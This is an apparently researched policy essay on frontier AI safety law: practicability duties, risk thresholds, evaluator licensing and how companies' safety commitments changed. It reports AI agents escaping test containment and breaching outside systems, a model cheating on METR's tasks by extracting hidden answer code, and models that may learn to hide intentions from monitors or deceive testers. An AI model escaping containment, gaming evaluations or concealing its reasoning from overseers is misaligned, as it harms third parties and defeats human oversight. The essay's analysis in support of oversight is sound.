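A developer can defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors use the same one. Rules that refer to the "state of the art" encourage this defence. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, likewise requires a framework to explain how the developer uses "widely-accepted" industry practices, which do not include a safeguard that only one company has adopted, however well it works.

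Several frameworks explicitly compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a competitor had a similar one. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model because it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

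The companies can reasonably argue that if a dangerous model is already on sale, keeping a second one off the market may protect hardly anyone and rewards the less careful company. But small additional risks accumulate. Suppose one company sells a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster. Five rivals then release models that each add a 1 in 5,000 chance, and each rival calls its own addition small. Together they have doubled the risk to about 1 in 500.

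A minimum standard based on the best performers, like the one in the Clean Air Act, would stop inadequate measures from counting as compliant in this way if it were backed by a limit on the remaining risk. Judging by SaferAI's figures, this standard could require much more of developers, since the best promises combined score almost three times the median.

### The release date sets the limit

One argument for fixed thresholds is that a developer can make better safeguards impracticable by choosing an early release date. This argument would apply to the duty of "reasonable precautions" that senators discussed in September. It would also apply to any duty that weighs a safeguard's cost, because delay is expensive.

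The date can matter a lot, as the example of the invented developer shows. For a $10 billion disaster, package B's extra cost of $90 million was about 11 times its yearly benefit. If package B also takes six months longer to install, and the developer expects to lose $500 million in sales during the delay, the total sacrifice rises to $590 million, about 74 times the yearly benefit.

Even a $100 billion disaster might not be enough to make package B compulsory, because the delay raises the package's cost from 1.1 times its benefit to 7.4 times. A regulator that required safeguards costing up to ten times their benefit would still require package B, but one with a limit of three times would not.

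The frameworks make this argument easier to raise. Companies often promise to develop safeguards when they need them rather than naming them in advance, so a model can be ready before its safeguards are. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on its commitment to stop if its safeguards fell short.

A law could state that delaying a model's release is a practicable precaution. It could also state that lost sales don't count against a delay if the developer lost them only because it started work on the safeguard too late. Ignoring every drawback of delay would go too far, since a delay can also keep a useful model from patients or researchers.

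### Paperwork stands in for results

Documents are easier to inspect than risks, so compliance with a law can come to depend on whether a developer wrote a report, hired an evaluator and answered on time. The FRONTIER Act's penalties are mostly for failing to do these things.

An audit can find a company compliant without checking whether its models are safe. In the policy SaferAI studied, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, more than most companies offered. But the review covered whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safe. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so the results of even a thorough test might not reach the public.

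The most direct remedy is to make some duties depend on a test result, such as the share of attempts in which government testers obtain instructions for a weapon. Employees could also expose misleading paperwork. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the House bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anthropic's rival draft includes whistleblower protections, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

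### Licensed and self-certified evaluators

Several of these remedies depend on an outside evaluator, and a bad evaluator could approve the same weak measures that the developer would have approved alone. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 started a dispute over how to prevent this. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that AI companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a critic who said evaluators could "self-certify".

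In comments included in thezvi's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that letting developers choose their own evaluators, without requiring the evaluators to be licensed, would start a race to the bottom. Evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic might trust itself to choose a good evaluator, but Bullock asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same.

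The draft's rule on payment would not solve this problem. Under that rule, an evaluator that fails a model still gets its fee, but the developer can hire someone else next time. An evaluator that wants to stay in business therefore has a reason to be lenient.

Despite his criticism, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred it to the FRONTIER Act in two respects, because it would employ evaluators continuously and give them better access to information. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators.

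The FRONTIER Act's supporters think licensing can turn competition between evaluators into an advantage. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that no legislature can write fixed tests fast enough to keep up with AI. Under the bill, the government would set the goal, and licensed verifiers would compete to find better ways of checking whether it is met. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. King adds that the system would attract former AI engineers and insurance experts, and traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

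King also writes that developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. He expects this to encourage good work, but Bullock gives a similar reason to expect the opposite. A thorough assessment takes longer than a careless one, so a developer in a hurry may see a thorough verifier as slow. The quality of the assessment then depends on whether the verifier is more afraid of losing its licence than of losing the client.

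Verifiers will have little to fear if the government waits for disasters before acting. Suppose a careless verifier approves ten models, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, a century would pass before one happened. For most of that time, a careful verifier that insisted on 1 in 5,000 would have the same record. Fathom's hope of holding verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would therefore be hard to fulfil for the worst risks.

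The bill also requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete, if the verifier departs seriously from its approved plan, or if it loses its independence from the AI industry. Panels of experts could advise on these decisions. To make them, officials would have to inspect the verifiers' work, perhaps by repeating some of their tests. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to establish the office that would do this work.

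Licensing also resolves only part of Bullock's objection. Companies in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier can use an unlicensed auditor with demonstrated competence. The bill forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Even the largest developers would choose their own licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent, which might reveal a problem but would not correct it. A regulator could remove the incentive by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself.

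### The 2026 incidents as a test of "practicable"

Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing reached computer systems outside the test. The best-known case is the OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the year's incidents killed large numbers of people or caused billions of dollars in damage. These escapes are useful examples because the companies were trying to contain the agents. Under a qualified duty, their compliance would depend on whether they had done what was practicable.

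Some precautions were plainly feasible. Security researchers have long studied malicious software on isolated computers. A company can have a second team check the settings before a test begins, or stop the test automatically if the agent contacts an unexpected address. It can also stop the activity altogether. The training pauses later in the year, discussed in a later section, required no new technology. Under the test in the factory dust case, a developer could hardly claim that such familiar precautions were impracticable.

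The answer is less certain when safety measures interfere with testing. A test without an internet connection cannot measure how well an agent does research online, and automatic stops will interrupt harmless tests. A developer might argue that full isolation was not *reasonably* practicable for every evaluation. But that argument is weakest for tests of an agent's ability to attack computers, where a mistake could hurt a stranger who gains nothing from the test.

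Other precautions may not have been feasible for any developer. A monitor that reliably detected when an agent intended to leave the test would have helped, but companies were still researching such methods. A fair assessment would therefore need records of what the developer knew before the test, because almost any precaution looks obvious afterwards.

Probably no AI safety law then in force clearly required even the simple precautions. SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, but it would have required isolation only if the developer had promised it in its framework. The low scores for loss-of-control safeguards suggest that few developers had, although SaferAI scored older versions of the frameworks. The EU's Article 55 required developers to mitigate "systemic" risks, but a developer could have argued that the risk of a breach of one company's systems was not systemic. Ordinary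 negligence law might have made a developer pay for the damage, but only after it occurred.

The newsletter author thezvi goes too far in arguing that the proposed federal thresholds would also have missed the Hugging Face breach because it did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, with no minimum harm, although it does not define "loss of control." Anthropic's draft would require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The criticism applies better to the power to stop a model, since a government using that power after a small breach would have to argue that the breach revealed a risk of a much larger one.

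A qualified duty could have been the stricter rule here. A law requiring developers to take every practicable precaution against their agents entering other people's systems would have applied before the first test, regardless of the likely damage, while a rule with a threshold of 50 deaths would not have covered those tests.

### Whether a weak duty is better than none

Even a duty to publish a vague framework helps outsiders scrutinize companies. SaferAI could compare twelve companies only because they had published their promises, and could detect xAI's changes only because both versions were public. Publication also helps settle what is practicable. If one company commits to a safeguard, its rivals will find it harder to tell a regulator that the safeguard is impossible. Stelling and colleagues also accept that flexible frameworks may suit a young field in which companies are still learning,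 though they think such frameworks are poorly suited to holding companies to account.

Procedural rules can make a feasibility-qualified duty much stricter without changing its wording. Suppose a developer releases its model with safety package A and says that package B was not feasible. If nobody reviews the claim, the developer counts as compliant. If a regulator can review it but must prove it false, the developer may still win, because it holds most of the evidence. If the developer has the burden of proof, it must explain why it could not install package B. If it must also publish that explanation, a competitor that has already installed package B can contradict it.

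Publishing reasons is not enough by itself. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, but the explanation did not keep the promise in place. Someone must have the power to reject bad reasons, though that power could be used unfairly. Bullock accepted that legislators might sensibly limit it if they did not trust the president to use it fairly. Anthropic had reason to worry, because CNA reports that the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

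A weak safety duty is worse than none if it replaces stronger protections. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that Anthropic's draft would leave the public less protected than existing law. By his reading, it would override much of SB 53 and stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model, while giving the federal government a power that was very hard to use. Cimino replied that federal law should override state law only where the national standard is strong, and promised to revise the wording. Most of Calvin's criticism would not apply to a weak federal duty that left state laws in place, because the dispute is mainly about what the draft would remove.

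Supporters of weak laws also hope that they will lead to stronger ones, because officials learn about the industry and voters get used to the idea of regulating it. Opponents fear that politicians will consider the problem solved. Psychologists have studied a similar question by testing whether people who grant a minor request become more willing to grant a major one. Beaman and colleagues combined such experiments in 1983 and found mixed results. Experiments on individuals are also weak evidence about legislatures.

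American pollution laws show that a feasibility standard can be replaced by a stricter one or remain in place for decades. Congress replaced its feasibility standard for car emissions with a required 90% cut within five years, but cities have had the "maximum extent practicable" standard for their storm drains since 1987. Legislators who accept a weak AI duty as a first step could give it an expiry date, so that Congress would have to reconsider it even if nobody was campaigning for a stronger one.

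## Whether AI risk can be measured against a threshold

A fixed threshold protects people only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Developers and legislators have proposed thresholds for four things, and those that are easier to measure are generally worse indicators of the danger.

| What the threshold fixes | What someone measures | How reliable the result is | How a developer could meet it and still be unsafe |
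|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | The estimated chance and size of a disaster | Poor, because there is little experience to learn from | Choose optimistic assumptions |
| Model capability | The model's test results, or what people achieve with its help | Better for short tasks than for long projects | Test too weakly, or stay just outside the definition |
| Protection in place | How many attacks succeed, or which security controls exist | Fair against known attacks, poor against new ones | Stop the testers but not a stronger attacker |
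| Computing power | The number of operations in training | Good | Train an equally dangerous model more efficiently |

A limit on training computation is the easiest to apply, but it is also easy to avoid. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If a better training method cuts that by 60%, the developer can make the same model with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, although the model is no safer.

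Protection is harder to measure because it depends on who is attacking. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared company frameworks and found two numerical limits in xAI's. xAI's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. The institute found that xAI had tied neither number to a particular threat or safeguard. A limit of 1 in 20 is also weak against a persistent user. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 versions would succeed more than half the time.

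A safeguard that stops ordinary criminals may fail against a government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5 model describes filters, access controls and security against theft. Anthropic accepted that a determined, well-resourced state could still have a "significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, but did not think such states were making this a priority.

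### Estimating the probability of harm

A limit on the probability of harm has advantages that the other three lack. Koessler and colleagues point out that it measures the risks of cyberattacks and epidemics in the same units, such as expected deaths, so developers are less likely to spend heavily on a small danger and neglect a larger one. It leaves developers free to invent their own safeguards. It also makes a company state what risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate, when it has less reason to excuse a high risk.

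Critics of risk thresholds mainly object that nobody can estimate the risk well. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on risk models and expert opinion, which are unreliable for rare disasters and dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their AI models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

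A developer's estimate of the risk its model adds depends on how many groups it assumes are trying to cause harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster without AI. The yearly risk is then 1 in 4,000. A model that makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises that risk by 40%, adding 1 in 10,000, which is the limit in the invented law from the first section. A developer that assumes one group instead of five will calculate an added risk of 1 in 50,000 and release the model. A developer that assumes 25 groups will calculate 1 in 2,000 and withhold it. An intelligence agency might know which assumption is closest, but the developer probably does not.

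Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them, mainly by helping companies set capability thresholds. To set one, a company would trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. A risk estimate above the limit could still lead to steps short of a ban, such as notifying the regulator or running another round of tests.

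This reduces the influence of a bad estimate but does not remove it. If the company assumed one group instead of five when it set its capability threshold, the threshold will be too high for every model it tests. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a threshold that appears to leave too much risk, if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. A company in a hurry could easily find such reasons. But the method would at least make companies consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how probable the disaster was.

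They also suggest ways to make low estimates harder to produce. For example, different assessors could estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total.

#### Deciding what to count

A legislator has to define a risk before anyone can estimate it. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a weapon that takes several years to build. Separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would permit about three times as much total risk as a single limit of the same size covering all three.

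The legislator must also decide what to compare a model's risk with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two options. A company can compare the risk with a standard fixed at some past date, which could hold back a careful developer if its rivals use weaker safeguards. Or it can count only the risk its model adds, as some frameworks already allow, but total risk could then rise gradually, which the forum calls "risk creep". The forum considers the choice an open question.

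#### Attempts since 2024

Researchers have since tried to produce the missing estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 technical report, applies the approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates how much AI raises the expected harm, and separates AI's effect on an attack's chance of success from its effects on the number of attacks and the choice of targets. The researchers present their figures as first estimates for others to criticise and improve.

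*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same approach to look for common limits that could replace companies' differing ones. It separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it, then estimates the added harm from benchmark scores and similar signs of ability. The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical limit. This suggests that legislators could set a limit on the probability of harm for cyberattacks sooner than for biological weapons, because cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data.

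Even a good estimate can mislead if it is a single number. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in a million chance of killing a million both come to one expected death, but a government might reasonably fear the larger disaster more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to present estimates without hiding uncertainty and the many routes to harm behind a simplified score.

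### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds because they consider test results much less uncertain than risk estimates. A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed that test results can be very uncertain too.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can handle. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculated the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

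GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
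| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure was far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

If a law barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual scoring and fail under either alternative. The law could specify the scoring method, but the right method depends on the danger. Cheating should probably count as failure if legislators want to know whether a model can do a researcher's job, but if they are worried about hacking, finding a weakness in the test is evidence of a dangerous ability.

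A safety margin would help with ordinary uncertainty, but it would also stop many models whose true values were well below the limit. Under the usual scoring, the interval for a model measured at 11.3 hours reached 40 hours, so a regulator that wanted to be confident of staying below 40 hours would have to stop models that measured only slightly above 11. No reasonable margin would cover the 24-fold difference between counting cheating as failure and counting it as success.

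METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well have been right, but it came from expert judgment rather than the measurement. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, and warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

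METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour. If a future model shows far fewer faults, METR will worry that it has learned to hide them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Many capability thresholds concern the help a model could give to amateurs, and the most direct way to measure that help is to watch amateurs work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a type of virus that does not cause disease. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

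Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did at least slightly better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence that they had no effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

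Suppose a threshold barred any model that doubled a novice's chance of success. The best estimate is below that threshold, but the interval extends above it. A developer required to prove that its model was under the threshold would fail, as would a regulator required to prove that it was over. In the earlier calculation with five groups, the same interval ranges from a one-quarter reduction in risk to an increase of about 1 in 2,500, which is four times the invented limit.

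A larger trial would give a clearer answer. It would need about 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds, according to a rough calculation from the observed success rates. A large AI company could afford that, but time is a greater obstacle. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released newer models by then.

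A trial of this kind can also overstate or understate the risk. This one left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a real attacker might fail. But newer models, better tools or more skilled users could produce a larger effect, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic had to make a similar judgment about help for experts before it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that currently limits their development. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called the judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models.

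The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise could not show how the generalists would have done without it. Six teams are also too few to measure how much specialist knowledge still mattered.

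However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered original, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

The wording of the threshold mattered as much as the evidence. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially increase its chances of making a novel weapon. That raises the risk even if the model cannot replace any of the experts. A developer can therefore honestly report both that its model is below a capability threshold and that the model makes a catastrophe more likely.

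Without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, Anthropic put new biology filters on the public version and planned to give only vetted users access to the unfiltered abilities. It had also applied the safeguards for a lower threshold, which covers helping people with basic scientific training to make known weapons, even though it could not say with full confidence that the model had crossed it.

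A law could require the same caution for every threshold by presuming that a model has crossed it unless the developer shows otherwise. Under such a law, Mythos 5 might have counted as crossing the threshold for novel weapons. In September, Anthropic again placed a successor, Mythos 5.1, below that threshold, "with some uncertainty".

### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some proposals define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Hernandez argues that a ban based on this definition could not take effect until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

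That is true of a ban on causing extinction, but not quite of a ban on AI that *could* cause it. A court could apply the second ban in advance, just as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But the court would have to decide how likely extinction was, and there is even less evidence on that than on biological weapons. Developers could also object that the rule did not tell them what to do, as San Francisco objected to the "end-result" terms in its water permit.

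Hernandez wants the law to prohibit measurable warning signs instead, with liability regardless of intent or actual harm. The proposal is modelled on nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Hernandez's illustrative signs for AI include copying itself without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematically deceiving people. Hernandez expects that if nobody defines such abilities precisely, legislators will settle for limits on computing power and companies' lawyers will find ways round them.

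Another LessWrong post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, questions whether the lack of an exact definition is a serious problem, since courts apply imprecise definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Companies might also treat fines as a business cost and barely comply with the wording of the law, as they do with tax law.

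Dangerous abilities are a better legal target than extinction because a model can be tested for them before release. But they are harder to measure than the comparison with plutonium suggests. A model can cheat on a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. A ban on "systematic deception" would be especially hard to apply, since a model with that ability might deceive the testers.

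### Whether a qualified duty avoids the problem

A duty to do what is practicable sets no risk threshold, but it still depends on measuring risk if cost counts. The British test, for example, requires an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

In the invented example of a $10 billion disaster, package B's extra cost was about 11 times its yearly benefit. If the developer had underestimated the risk under both packages tenfold, the cost would be only 1.1 times the benefit; if it had overestimated both tenfold, the cost would be about 112 times the benefit. A regulator that required safeguards costing up to ten times their benefit would therefore require package B in the first case but not the second. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions is also vulnerable to errors in the risk estimate whenever a court weighs the danger against the cost.

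An official list of good practice would spare individual developers this calculation, but someone would still have to decide which safeguards are worth including. Combining a fixed minimum with a qualified duty also requires an estimate, because the regulator has to know roughly how large a risk is to tell which duty determines the outcome.

A developer needs less information to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" than to meet a threshold, because it only has to know which safeguards work better. Suppose testers obtain weapons instructions in 5% of attempts against safeguard package A and 1% against package B. Package B protects better against those attacks whether there are five groups of attackers or 25, because a mistake about the number of groups changes both risk estimates by the same proportion.

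Some comparisons are harder to make. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising a model in training when its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, because the penalty could teach the model to conceal them. A developer could then see fewer warning signs while the danger stayed the same or grew. Even a clear comparison shows only that package B is safer than package A, not that B is safe enough. The duty does not require anyone to measure whether a package is safe enough.

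Uncertainty also has milder consequences for a developer under the British test than under an absolute duty, even if the developer bears the burden of proof under both. A developer that cannot prove its case has to buy package B under the British test, but has to withhold the model under the absolute duty.

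## Whether AI companies' fixed commitments have held

Until legislators set a threshold for every developer, the main fixed limits on frontier models are the ones developers set for themselves. California can now penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework first. These limits show how long a fixed commitment lasts when a company is free to drop it and it doesn't bind rivals. Anthropic withdrew the best-known commitment of this kind in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models or training at considerable cost.

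### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Its main commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to apply the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, still contained a commitment, absolute in form, not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

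The commitment had its main test in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards against model theft and against misuse for chemical and biological weapons without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It later described the cost as reasonable. In the same month, it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders was the larger danger. That may be right, but the change shows how easily a company can adjust its own limit just as the limit starts to apply.

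Anthropic had already loosened some precise requirements after missing them. Its lapses in the policy's first year included finishing one round of tests three days late and, in one area, not designing its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the lapses had created minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The 2024 version allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three and replaced the sixfold margin with more general requirements. The precise deadline made a three-day delay detectable, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done, but it did not stop Anthropic from relaxing the rule.

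### What replaced it

In a post explaining version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

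Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic "cannot commit" to following all of the recommendations unilaterally. The company promises to delay a "highly capable" model only in two situations, which depend on its competitors.

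| Anthropic's position | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
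| A close competitor has weak or unknown safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The case in the last row will probably be the most common. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a company rarely has strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models.

The definition of "highly capable" limits the commitment further. In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not count if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools and the tools restored it, they would have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasoned that progress might then continue at the same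 rate instead of accelerating, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Some safeguards remain. If Anthropic justifies a risky decision largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already create, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the table does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

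thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. The first claim needs qualifying. By Anthropic's account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals continued. It therefore withdrew the promise before having to keep it. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and rivals and legislators cannot rely on one that the company can withdraw as that moment approaches. Defenders answer that rigid promises in a fast-changing field can tie a company to measures that no longer make anyone safer.

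Version 3.0 also introduced public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding, and Anthropic has met some of them. One was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This shows that a company can meet a goal that nobody enforces, but Anthropic had chosen this one because it thought it was achievable.

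### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace of development and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

A hypothetical example shows how much this argument requires. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, and a careful company's model would add 1 in 5,000. Releasing the careful company's model would raise the total risk by a fifth if the rival's risk stayed the same. The release makes the world safer only if the careful company's presence cuts its rival's risk by more than a fifth, to below 1 in 1,250. The careful company might achieve this by attracting the rival's customers or persuading the rival to copy its safeguards.

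Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company's responsible practices influence other AI companies, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become more interested in it. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own.

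But Amodei concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If they are right, Anthropic's presence may increase the risk its rivals pose. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the dispute.

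The argument is also stronger for misuse, where criminals can use a rival's model instead, than for loss of control. If a company's AI agents escape during a test, the company could have prevented that escape by not running the test, however careless its rivals are.

### Exceptions for competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had an explicit exception under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. As conditions for using the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

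The last two conditions may permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose attackers get past OpenAI's filters in 1% of attempts and past a rival's in 20%. OpenAI could let its rate rise to 10% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because serious attackers would use the rival's model. That argument would be much weaker for relaxing controls on OpenAI's own agents, since a rival's model would not make those agents less dangerous.

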